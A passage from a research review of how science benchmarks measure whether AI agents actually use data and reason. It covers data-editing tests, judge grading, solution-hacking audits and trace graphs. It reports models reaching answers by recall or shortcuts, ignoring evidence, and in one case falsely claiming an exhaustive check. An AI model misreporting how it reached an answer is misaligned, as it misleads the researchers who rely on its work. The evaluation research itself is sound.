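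Three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) ran in the Claude Code scaffold, and two GPT-5.6 models (Sol and Terra) ran in Codex CLI. Each model ran three times on every version. Sonnet 5 also ran once per version in Biomni, a scaffold for biomedical research. No agent had web access. Each gave an answer, its confidence and a judgement of whether the data supported the answer.

Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) combines the results:

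EGA = Pr[*a*(*E*) = *c* and (*a*(*E*<sub>w</sub>) ≠ *a*(*E*) or flag(*E*<sub>w</sub>)) and *a*(*E*<sub>r</sub>) = *c*′]

Here *E* is the original data, *E*<sub>w</sub> is the data with the evidence withdrawn, and *E*<sub>r</sub> is the data with the evidence reversed. The agent's answer on each is *a*, the correct answer on the original data is *c*, and *c*′ is the option that the reversed data support. The flag is an explicit statement that the data do not support an answer. To count, an agent must answer *c* on *E*, change its answer or give the flag on *E*<sub>w</sub>, and answer *c*′ on *E*<sub>r</sub>. A stricter version of the measure requires the flag on *E*<sub>w</sub>.

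The same runs divide ordinary accuracy into parts. Zhang and Li classify each correct answer by what the agent did on the edited data.

| Evidence withdrawn | Evidence reversed | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer or raises the flag | Follows the data | Derived |
| Keeps its answer | Follows the data | Eliminated |
| Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer | Recalled |
| Changes its answer or raises the flag | Keeps its answer | Responds to withdrawal only |
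| Either | Chooses a third option or gives no answer | Other |

The shares in the five rows add up to the agent's accuracy, and the first equals its EGA.

### The missing gene

One question asks which gene identified endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 (marked correct) and PAX7. Zhang and Li's reference statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 had the highest value in the original file.

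The researchers removed the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the file. Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose it as "the only option left", which earned full marks. To reverse the evidence, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that the data supported PAX7.

All 16 runs chose PECAM1 on the original data. They differed on the edited versions:

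| Runs | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (3 runs) | PECAM1, with a flag | PAX7 | Derived |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (2 runs) | PECAM1 | PAX7 | Eliminated |
| Opus 5.5 (3), Sonnet 5 (3), GPT-5.6-Sol (3), GPT-5.6-Terra (1), Biomni (1) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | Recalled |

Accuracy on this question was therefore 16 out of 16, but EGA was 3 out of 16. On the swapped data, the 11 runs that ignored the change would have received full marks, and the 5 that followed it would have received none.

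The "recalled" label covers more than one way of reaching an answer. Opus said it chose by elimination on the withdrawn data, but its runs count as recalled because it kept PECAM1 after the swap. PDGFRB, TRDN and PAX7 are well-known markers of other cells, so an agent that rules them out from general knowledge will choose PECAM1 whatever the file contains, just like an agent that remembers the answer. Only an agent that rules options out by looking at the data will show the "eliminated" pattern.

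### How much accuracy depended on the data

The table gives results for all 18 questions. "Credit after withdrawal" is the score agents earned for the original key when the evidence for it was gone.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Credit after withdrawal | Runs that followed reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
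| Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| **Average of these Claude agents** | **95%** | **83%** | **77%** | **61%** | **41%** |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 72% | 67% | 39% |

Random variation between runs explains very little of the gap between accuracy and EGA. The Claude agents gave the same answer 98% of the time when only the order and labels of the data changed, which matches their consistency on two runs with identical files.

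The Claude agents' median time per run rose from 30 seconds on the original data to 49 seconds on the withdrawn data, and the extra analysis usually confirmed that something was missing. In 35% of the withdrawn runs, the agents stated that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but they still chose the key in 84% of those runs. Because the questions had no option to decline, choosing the key was often the only way to score. The withdrawn runs are therefore weaker evidence against the agents than the reversed runs, in which the data supported one of the options. The Claude agents kept the original key in 30% of the reversed runs.

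About a fifth of the Claude agents' correct answers fell into the eliminated group, and a similar share into the recalled group.

Ranking the agents by EGA instead of accuracy nearly reversed their order. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol answered every question correctly but had the lowest EGA, while Haiku 4.5 had the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between accuracy and EGA was −0.54, which is not statistically significant with six agents. Haiku's lead is partly an artefact, because it sometimes changed its answer when data was withdrawn without reporting the missing data. Under the strict measure, all the agents scored between 17% and 28%. The results are good evidence that accuracy does not show how agents use data, but they only weakly support the conclusion that less accurate agents use it better.

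### Hiding the gene names

An agent might ignore reversed data because it can't analyse them properly, or because it trusts what it already knows. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name in the data, question, options and background with a meaningless code. The reference statistic still supported the same options. The table shows the averages for the Claude agents.

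| Measure | Gene names visible | Gene names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Runs that followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Credit after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

When the agents had no names to recognise, they answered 91% of the questions correctly, which shows that they could do the analysis. They also followed reversed data far more often. The GPT models changed in the same way, from 53% to 93% for Sol and from 53% to 87% for Terra. The models could still easily answer one question without data because they recognised the study from its background, but excluding that question did not change the overall pattern.

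Hiding names did less to reduce the credit agents earned on questions whose data had been withdrawn, because they could still eliminate the wrong options. When the gene in the correct answer was missing from the data, agents checked the other three, found that none fitted, and chose the fourth.

One result fits less well with the idea that prior knowledge is to blame. When the names were visible, the Claude agents followed reversed data in 62% of the runs in which their no-data answer had been correct, and in 57% of the others. If that idea were right, the first figure should have been lower than the second. The second group is small, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment with hidden names. Zhang and Li also point out that replacing names with codes removes other cues in the wording, and they treat competition from prior knowledge as an important explanation but not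 the only one.

Zhang and Li ran a further test on problems where the agent had little to recall. GeneBench-Pro, a set of genetics problems, uses artificial data, and OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* explains that controlling how the data are made allows exact grading against known answers. Zhang and Li chose four problems in which an edit changes the true answer in a known way. In one, swapping the patient and control samples changes the answer from 2.40 to −2.40. Opus 5.5 answered 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 on the swapped data. Its answer correctly changed sign, but both estimates were too far from the true values to earn any marks.

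Across the four problems, the Claude agents' answers changed as they should in 53% of cases, while two runs on identical data agreed in 47%. The agents mainly struggled here to get accurate and repeatable results. An agent whose answers depend on the data can therefore still score low on this benchmark, while an agent can score high on BAISBench without relying on the data.

### Graders and repairs

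Many evaluations use a language model to judge the agent's work as well as its final answer. Zhang and Li gave two judges, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the question, the original answer key and a shortened record of the agent's analysis. They did not tell the judges that the data had been edited.

The measure was how often a grader gave a higher score to a run that followed the reversed data than to one that didn't, counting ties as half. A perfect grader would reach 1, and random scores would give 0.5. The Opus judge reached 0.12 and the GPT judge 0.10, about the same as the benchmark's own scoring, which reached 0.11.

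The benchmark's result is unsurprising because it compares each answer with a key that the edit has made wrong. The judges' results are more informative because the judges could see what the agents had found. Still, a judge with a trusted key has some reason to think an answer that contradicts it is wrong.

The judges' treatment of missing evidence is harder to defend. After Zhang and Li deleted the gene TMPRSS2 from one dataset, Sonnet 5 reported that the gene was missing and called its answer "a low-confidence extrapolation", based partly on prior knowledge. The Opus judge gave that run six out of ten. In another case, three agents in three scaffolds reported that the file contained no samples of deep tooth decay, then answered a question about deep tooth decay from general knowledge. Each received seven out of ten.

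The agents' own reports were more useful. After a reversal, Claude claimed full support from the data in 84% of the runs where it followed the new data, but in 13% of the runs where it kept the old key. An evaluator could collect these reports just by asking for them.

Zhang and Li tried three repairs, each of which dealt with a different problem.

| Repair | Improvement | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
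| Add the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" | The Claude agents' credit after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31% | Their credit for ignoring reversed data fell only from 30% to 21% |
| Tell the judge that matching the key is not enough and that the agent's analysis must support the answer | The Opus judge's figure rose from 0.12 to 0.83, and the GPT judge's from 0.10 to 0.73 | The judges still gave some credit to answers without evidence |
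| Compare the agent's answer on reversed data with its own original answer | Agents get credit for following the data even when their estimates are inaccurate | The method requires an edit with an exactly known effect on the true answer |

The first repair is also relevant to the dispute over BixBench. The Claude agents chose the new option in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never on the original data. In this test, declining reflected competence rather than general caution. But BixBench's questions are much harder than these, which the agents found easy. An agent that struggles with the analysis may be less able to tell inadequate data from a difficult problem.

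### When ignoring the data is reasonable

A scientist may be right to suspect a file that contradicts well-established biology. The gene RHO carries the instructions for the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells. In one reversed dataset, Sonnet 5 found that RHO was far more active in cone cells than in rods. It concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from known biology. The file was indeed wrong, because Zhang and Li had moved the values from one cell type to the other.

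They give two replies to this objection. In most of the runs where the agent kept the original key, it never mentioned a conflict with known biology. Agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than reversals overall (67% compared with 61%). Reasonable suspicion therefore can't explain most of the failures.

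However, the replies do not remove a weakness in EGA, which gives credit for reporting a problem when the evidence is withdrawn but not when it is reversed. Sonnet's answer about RHO therefore counted as a failure, as if it had ignored the file. A fairer rule would also accept a response that states which option the data support and explains why the agent doubts them. The experiment with hidden names can't resolve this either, because an agent that doesn't know which gene is RHO has no reason to find the result suspicious.

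Agents can also err by following bad data. An agent that scored 100% on EGA by accepting whatever a file contained would be unreliable when the file was wrong. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that receive accurate results from their tools, misleading results, or none. Agents given persistently misleading results can do worse than those relying only on their own knowledge. *BioAgent Bench* reports that agents able to complete whole bioinformatics procedures failed in some tests with corrupted inputs or decoy files.

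### How far the results extend

The 18 questions are a small and unusual sample. Zhang and Li made each edit by hand and could use only questions that a single calculation would answer, which excluded most of BAISBench. Six of the 18 ask for a marker gene, and the Claude agents scored 96% on those without any data. Two others allow a second reasonable analysis, but excluding them raised the share of runs that followed reversed data only from 61% to 65%.

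The 18 questions may also be easier to recall than the rest of the benchmark. GPT-5 answered 53% of BAISBench without data, while the newer models in this experiment answered 74% to 89% of their 18 questions. Better models or easier questions could explain the difference. The 41% figure is good evidence that an agent can score high while depending only weakly on the data, but it is not an estimate for scientific agents in general.

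Agents may behave differently when a task has no established answer to remember. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested language models on the design of CRISPR screens, experiments that alter many genes to find the few that affect a chosen trait. The models chose genes in rounds and saw after each round which ones had an effect. An earlier study had found that several agents largely ignored such results. In the newer tests, every model made worse choices when the researchers removed the results, so the models were using them. This comparison is an average, so it does not show which individual choices depended on the results.

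## Audits of the reasoning behind correct answers

Researchers can edit an agent's data only when a question comes with data and they know how the edit should change the answer. Many science questions have no data files, so the only evidence of the model's reasoning is its written solution. An auditor can read that solution and judge whether it supports the answer. Zhang and Li proved that a single run cannot establish that an answer depended on the evidence, but an audit can find correct answers that lack proper support.

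The simplest audits look for faulty steps. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports quality scores for 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers had reasoning that scored below the study's threshold. On ARC, the multiple-choice test of school science, the average was 51%. However, these are very small models, and an error in one step doesn't mean the model reached its answer some other way.

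Another approach is to make the model defend its answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify their answer in detail.

### Solution hacking

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, asked whether models had done the reasoning that each problem was designed to test. They define solution hacking as reaching the correct answer while replacing an essential step of that reasoning with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fits. To decide whether a solution is a hack, an auditor asks:

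1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test?
2. Does it bypass the skill in question, or use that skill in an unusual way?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. Its solution was a hack. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that the figure matched, and answered without calculating the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). A legitimate solution to a similar problem also tested a candidate, iron, but first derived an equation that any answer had to satisfy. It then checked all the conditions and used the equation to rule out the alternatives.

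The definition explicitly permits answering a multiple-choice question by eliminating options. An agent that answered B to the enzyme question by rejecting A, C and D would therefore pass this audit, although it would not earn credit for evidence-grounded accuracy. The audit is also unsuitable for questions meant to test recall or retrieval, which would exclude most of LitQA2.

The definition is too strict in one respect. In Ren and colleagues' main example, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested the numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied the primes in sets of six until a product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model searched for the primes instead of using number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so if the tests and the multiplication were right, the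 match proves that the answer is correct. By the definition of derivation used here, the model derived it. Some of the "hacked" answers are therefore well supported, even though the model used a method that the examiner did not intend.

### How often the audit found shortcuts

Ren and colleagues needed a way to audit thousands of solutions, so they first had 21 annotators with PhD-level expertise label 300. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had written these solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each solution was labelled by one annotator, who did not know what an automatic auditor had decided.

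The experts judged 35.2% of the solutions to be hacks. The team had deliberately included extra suspicious solutions, so this figure does not estimate how common hacks are. Only one expert judged each solution, so agreement between experts could not be measured.

The team then built a judge from the same three models, which vote on each solution. If one of the models wrote the solution, it does not vote, and the other two must agree before the solution counts as a hack. The judge agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean and missed 39% of the hacks.

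That agreement is only modest, since a judge that called every solution clean would have agreed with the experts about 65% of the time. In chemistry, such a judge would have agreed 67% of the time, slightly more often than the actual judge did (64.9%). The chemistry results are therefore much weaker evidence than those for mathematics, where agreement was 79.6%.

Ren and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, because the judge missed more real hacks than it reported false ones. A separate correction for how they chose the 300 solutions also raises the estimates for the three models that wrote them, for example from 31% to about 37% in mathematics. The correction covers right and wrong answers together, so it is less certain that the rates for correct answers alone are too low.

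The judge found far more shortcuts on harder problems:

| Level | Problems | All models | Strongest version of each model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Textbook problems and easier mathematics | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Medium | Science and mathematics contests | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Hard | Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 26.3% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because only the strong models took the easy problems, while all models took the rest. Both columns also count shortcuts in solutions with wrong answers, although the definition covers only solutions with correct answers. They measure how often models try shortcuts, not how much shortcuts raise their scores.

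To measure the effect on scores, Ren and colleagues use derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA):

DAA = E[*C*(1 − *H*)]

Here *C* is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 otherwise, *H* is 1 if the solution is a hack and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all the problems. A solution counts only if it is correct and not a hack. The table shows results for some of the eleven models on the medium and hard problems combined.

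| Model | Accuracy | Share of correct answers that were hacks | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of the eleven models but came third on DAA, behind Kimi K3 and Gemini. Gemini's figure may overstate its performance, because the judge could flag its solutions only if both remaining models agreed.

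The share of correct answers that were hacked ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%. GPT-4.1 had the highest share, but it gave only about 32 correct answers, and the next highest share was 28.8%. The table doesn't support Ren and colleagues' claim that the share grows steeply as models get weaker. GPT-5.2 was less than half as accurate as GPT-5.5, yet its share was slightly smaller.

Newer versions of a model usually took fewer shortcuts. The shortcut rate fell from 49.5% with GPT-5.1 to 37.0% with GPT-5.4. It fell from 50.3% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% with Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8.

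In this audit, models had to write a final answer, which a grader compared with the reference answer. Many of the shortcuts therefore work without answer options, so removing the options from a benchmark would not prevent them.

### Telling models to avoid shortcuts

If a model takes a shortcut to an answer it could have derived, forbidding the shortcut should make it produce the derivation. Ren and colleagues tested this by giving the three models in their judge extra instructions for medium and hard problems. Every version of the instructions allowed a model to state that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

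| Instruction | Accuracy | DAA | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| The method determines the mark, but exhaustive search is allowed where the problem calls for it | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Do not use any of these listed shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Prove that the answer is the only possible one | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Name the method first, then mark each key step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

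Given the instructions, the models abstained much more often than they produced new derivations. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models mostly could not derive the answers they had reached by shortcuts.

The strictest instruction also lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. Of that drop, 4.8 points came from losing correct answers reached by shortcuts, and 3.4 from losing those reached by solutions of the kind the judge accepted. In physics, the instruction reduced DAA from 26.7% to 20.9%, so the models were giving up on problems they could solve. In chemistry, the list of banned shortcuts raised DAA from 31.1% to 37.2%, which suggests that models sometimes take a shortcut when they could solve the problem without one.

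A model told that its method will be graded might also present a guess as a derivation, and the judge would have trouble detecting this. In one solution, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An early version of the judge accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

Ren and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Developers often reward reasoning models for the correct final answer, which favors a guess that passes a quick check over giving up. They did not test this, and one result suggests that such training doesn't have to produce bad reasoning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a model that learnt to solve logic problems with rewards for final answers alone. Across 1,768 of its correct solutions, 94.6% of the steps were logically sound, and in 89.4% of the solutions the answer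 followed from the earlier steps. The second figure is probably too low, because the check could reject arguments by elimination even when they were valid. But logic problems offer few facts to recall, so a model may have less opportunity for shortcuts than in chemistry.

### Turning an agent's trace into a graph

A scientific agent's trace also contains its experiments and their results, so an auditor can examine how the agent handled evidence. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to discover something hidden. In one, the agent had to identify the ions in a solution by adding reagents, with too little of the sample to try everything. Another domain used a real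 atomic force microscope.

The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple scaffolds. The best agents succeeded every time on some of the procedural tasks. On the hardest version of the ion task, the best agent succeeded 28% of the time.

To study how the agents worked, the team turned a sample of traces into graphs:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages. It labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgements, and any commitment to an answer that the agent refused to revise. Every result from a tool counted as evidence.
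2. It then added arrows between them. An arrow might connect a hypothesis to its test, a result to the judgement it informed, or an old hypothesis to its replacement.
3. The team searched the finished graphs for patterns. A result with no arrow leading out of it, for example, was evidence that the agent had ignored.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
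| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Made a claim without testing it | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revised a hypothesis after evidence against it | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The agent's candidate, an isopropyl ester, should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" and then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

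### What the rates mean

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that the 68% is the share of 619 annotated runs in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. It does not mean that agents ignored most of their evidence. If an agent collected 20 results and had a 5% chance of overlooking each, 64% of its runs would contain at least one oversight. Collecting more results creates more chances for an oversight, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most successful model and the one that used its tools most, had the highest rate.

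Some of the ignored evidence was probably unimportant, since a list of files counts as evidence just as a spectrum does. The rate was higher for procedural tasks (82%) than for tasks that required the agent to form and test hypotheses (60%).

The 26% revision rate is also a share of all runs, including those in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. It is more useful to compare this rate with the share of runs in which the agent left a contradiction unresolved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis in response to evidence in 41% of runs and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. The text of an appendix gives its revision rate as 4%, but the 41% in the table fits the overall rate of 26% much better.

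Another weakness is that a model labeled the traces. Three experts reviewed its labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them. But they mainly judged labels and arrows the model had already added, which is a poor test of whether it had missed any. The team had told the model to leave out any arrow it was uncertain about, and it processed only 20 messages at a time. If an agent used a result much later in its run, the graph could show that result as ignored.

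The annotated traces include both successful and failed runs, so the rates don't show how many correct answers rested on poor reasoning. The rates are good evidence that these agents often left hypotheses untested and results unused, but much weaker evidence about how often this mattered. The models are also all older than those that Zhang and Li tested, and newer ones may handle evidence better.

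### Short questions that predict success on long tasks

The same study contains some of the best evidence for multiple-choice questions. For each domain, the team wrote 20 to 29 questions on the reasoning its tasks require, and a separate set on the facts. The questions had four to six options. Two experts reviewed each question and rejected it if the answer was easy to find online or the distractors were implausible.

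The team analysed the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, *P* is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, *P* is 73% if *a* is 1 and 95% if *a* is 3. A right answer to a sharp, difficult question therefore raises the estimate of ability more than a right answer to an easy one.

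The team estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning separately in each domain. They then predicted how often the agents would succeed at the full tasks, using these two estimates, the domain, the breadth of the task, the scaffold and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions.

In the body of their paper, Ríos-García and colleagues report that reasoning ability was the largest predictor, with 41.4% of the explained variance. The domain and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. In the abstract, however, they attribute the 41.4% to the base model as a whole, and in an appendix they give 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning together, with an uncertainty range that starts at 41.4%. The exact contribution of reasoning is therefore unclear, but in all three versions the choice of model mattered far more than the scaffold.

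The raw scores show where the questions worked. Each cell lists results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, in that order. The last column covers agents in the tool-calling scaffold on the narrowest version of each task.

| Domain | Score on reasoning questions | Success on full tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying ions | 70%, 30%, 60% | 56%, 6%, 16% |
| Working out a hidden circuit | 70%, 40%, 45% | 73%, 0%, 47% |
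| Planning a chemical synthesis | 90%, 85%, 85% | 88%, 85%, 78% |
| Molecular simulation | 95%, 95%, 95% | 80%, 13%, 60% |

For ions and circuits, about 20 short questions ranked the models in the same order as the full tasks did. For molecular simulation, the questions were so easy that they didn't distinguish between models that performed very differently as agents.

With only three models, the analysis can't separate reasoning from the other things that make one model better than another. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, produced badly formatted responses in 41% of its traces, which lowered its success for reasons mostly unrelated to science. The result supports the limited claim that careful questions closely tied to a task can help predict which agents will do well at it. It doesn't show whether an agent derived any particular answer.

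### Whether written reasoning produced the answer

Both audits rely on a model's written reasoning, which may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several experiments that cast doubt on its faithfulness. In one, 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps models wrote had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. In another, strings of dots could replace readable reasoning.

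Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) draw the most sceptical conclusion. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, they argue that people should not read the text a model produces before its answer as a record of thinking. A model that writes "aha" has not necessarily realised anything. Kambhampati's group found that models trained on incorrect or irrelevant reasoning could do as well on a formal task as models trained on correct reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, found that further training with rewards made models' solutions more accurate but did not make their written reasoning more valid.

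Kambhampati hypothesizes, according to Quanta Magazine, that the models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the extra text makes a good answer more likely to come up, much as muttering can jog a person's memory. He told Science News that it is generally impossible to tell whether a system solved a problem by reasoning or from memory. He doesn't deny that the models work, and he was impressed when one solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

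Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objects that some of the best-known criticism concerns obsolete models. He told Quanta Magazine that a training quirk explained the failures Apple researchers had reported, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it. This is a fair reply to claims that the models can't solve certain problems, but it doesn't show that their written reasoning is faithful. *State over Tokens*, by Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, describes written reasoning as a place where a model stores intermediate results, which can be useful to the model even if the text misleads a human reader.

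If Kambhampati is right, DAA can still measure how many answers came with a sound written argument, but not how many the model derived. A valid proof supports its conclusion however the model found it, so a scientist can rely on the proof for that answer. The proof is weaker evidence of how well the model would do on a new problem, since the model may have recalled the result before writing the proof.

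Agents' traces are less vulnerable to this criticism. Kambhampati and colleagues explicitly exclude tool calls and their results from it, because these have a meaning outside the model. An auditor does not have to trust an agent's stated reasons to check whether it ran an experiment. It is harder to tell whether the agent ignored the result, since it could use a result without mentioning it.

Ríos-García and colleagues also have some evidence that the contents of a trace affect what an agent does next. They started some runs with all but the last step or two of an earlier failed run. On the spectroscopy and ion tasks, this reduced the success rate to 12% or less. But those steps included tool calls and results as well as reasoning, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the drop.

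Audits of written reasoning are also becoming harder to carry out, because newer models show less of their reasoning.

Kevin Jablonka and N. M. Anoop Krishnan, who co-wrote the study, are more hopeful than Kambhampati. They told Science News that agents can already be very useful for well-defined tasks, and Krishnan expects understanding their limitations will help researchers improve them. In the paper, the team proposes making the reasoning process itself a target of training, since changing the scaffold made so little difference.

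Kambhampati's criticism suggests that a model rewarded under that plan for writing about hypotheses and revisions might learn to write about them without changing how it reaches its answers. Rewarding an agent for running an experiment that could refute its hypothesis would be safer, because the tool call shows whether the agent ran it.

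## Open-answer and workflow versions of science benchmarks

Some benchmark makers have rebuilt their own tests so that an agent has to write an answer or carry out a piece of research instead of choosing from listed options. The best-documented case is LABBench2, which Laurent and colleagues released in 2026 to replace LAB-Bench. It has 1,912 tasks, counting every figure and table question three times because each comes in three versions.

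### From LAB-Bench to LABBench2

The table compares some of the old tasks with their replacements. The scores are the highest on Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard. Its latest runs date from March 2026, so current models may do better.

| New task | What the old version required | What the new version requires | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA3 | Find a result in the literature and choose an option | Find the result and state it | 85.1% |
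| FigQA2 | Read a figure supplied as an image and choose an option | Find the paper, find the figure in it and state the answer | 42.6% |
| ProtocolQA2 | Choose the option that explains what went wrong | Find an error in a longer protocol and name it | 61.6% |
| SeqQA2 | Choose an option about a DNA or other sequence in the prompt | Analyse or design sequences, sometimes after finding them | 44.2% |
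| CloningQA | Choose an option about one aspect of a cloning project | Design the whole procedure | 35.7% |

Most of the literature questions are new, and the rest are LitQA2 questions reworded to make sense without answer options. The high score on these questions suggests that an agent able to find the right paper hardly needs the options.

The figure questions are more informative because they come in three versions, which give the model the figure as an image, the whole paper as a PDF, or only the question. GPT-5.2 had the best score on all three, with 66.3%, 64.4% and 42.6% respectively. With about 100 questions, the first two scores are too close to tell apart, so it had little trouble locating a figure in a paper. But it lost 22 points when it also had to find the paper and extract the figure.

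For the protocol questions, experts planted an error in a laboratory procedure that would clearly ruin the result, such as a wrong incubation temperature. They described a failed experiment and asked which error would explain it. The prompt limits the model to one answer, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. Edison Scientific, the company that built LABBench2, reports on its *ProtocolQA2* leaderboard page that Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.6% without tools and 61.6% with tools and a high reasoning setting.

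This format still gives the test-taker some help. A model that has memorized a published protocol could spot the altered temperature by comparison, although some of the protocols are unpublished. The model is also told that the protocol contains an error, whereas a biologist whose experiment failed may have followed a sound protocol badly.

The cloning tasks changed most. Cloning here means inserting a piece of DNA into a larger molecule that cells will copy. The old questions described a realistic project but asked about only a narrow part of it, and models eventually scored above the human level. In the new version, a model must choose or design the DNA and enzymes and write out every step in a simple formal language. A program then checks the components and simulates the procedure from start to finish.

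There are only 14 cloning tasks, so the best score of 35.7% means five correct designs. GPT-5.2 produced four. It got the same score in a June 2026 run of the independent version of Laurent and colleagues' benchmark that Generality Labs maintains, but it refused about 40% of the tasks on biosecurity grounds and solved roughly half of those it attempted. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether the model can design a cloning procedure.

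### Why scores fell

Accuracy on LABBench2 was 26 to 46 points lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model. That range can't apply to every task, since a model that scored 85.1% on LitQA3 could have scored at most 15 points higher on the LAB-Bench version.

Laurent and colleagues attribute the fall to several changes, including open answers, retrieval and the use of files, so it cannot all be credited to the missing options. They also wrote new questions, lengthened the protocols and asked for more obscure database entries. On the figure questions, GPT-5.2's score fell by 24 points between the image version and the retrieval version, although both require open answers.

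Tools matter about as much. GPT-5.2 averaged 34.5% across the benchmark without them and 60.9% with tools and a high reasoning setting.

Some of the fall also comes from the loss of lucky guesses. To measure the effect of the format, researchers would have to give models the same new questions with and without answer options, but LABBench2 has no multiple-choice version.

### Two formats from the same findings

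*HeurekaBench* offers a closer comparison, because its open and multiple-choice questions come from the same findings. Language models extracted ten findings from each of 22 recent papers on single cells and wrote code to reproduce them. Human reviewers ran the code and kept 41 findings, from 13 papers, that it reproduced. Language models then turned these findings into questions, and filtering left 50 of each type.

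One open-answer question is how the activity of cytokines, a group of signalling proteins, changes in ageing muscle. One multiple-choice question is which cell types become more common in aged muscle, with B cells, Schwann cells, T cells and vascular cells as the options. Some of the multiple-choice questions have more than one correct option, which makes blind guessing less likely to succeed.

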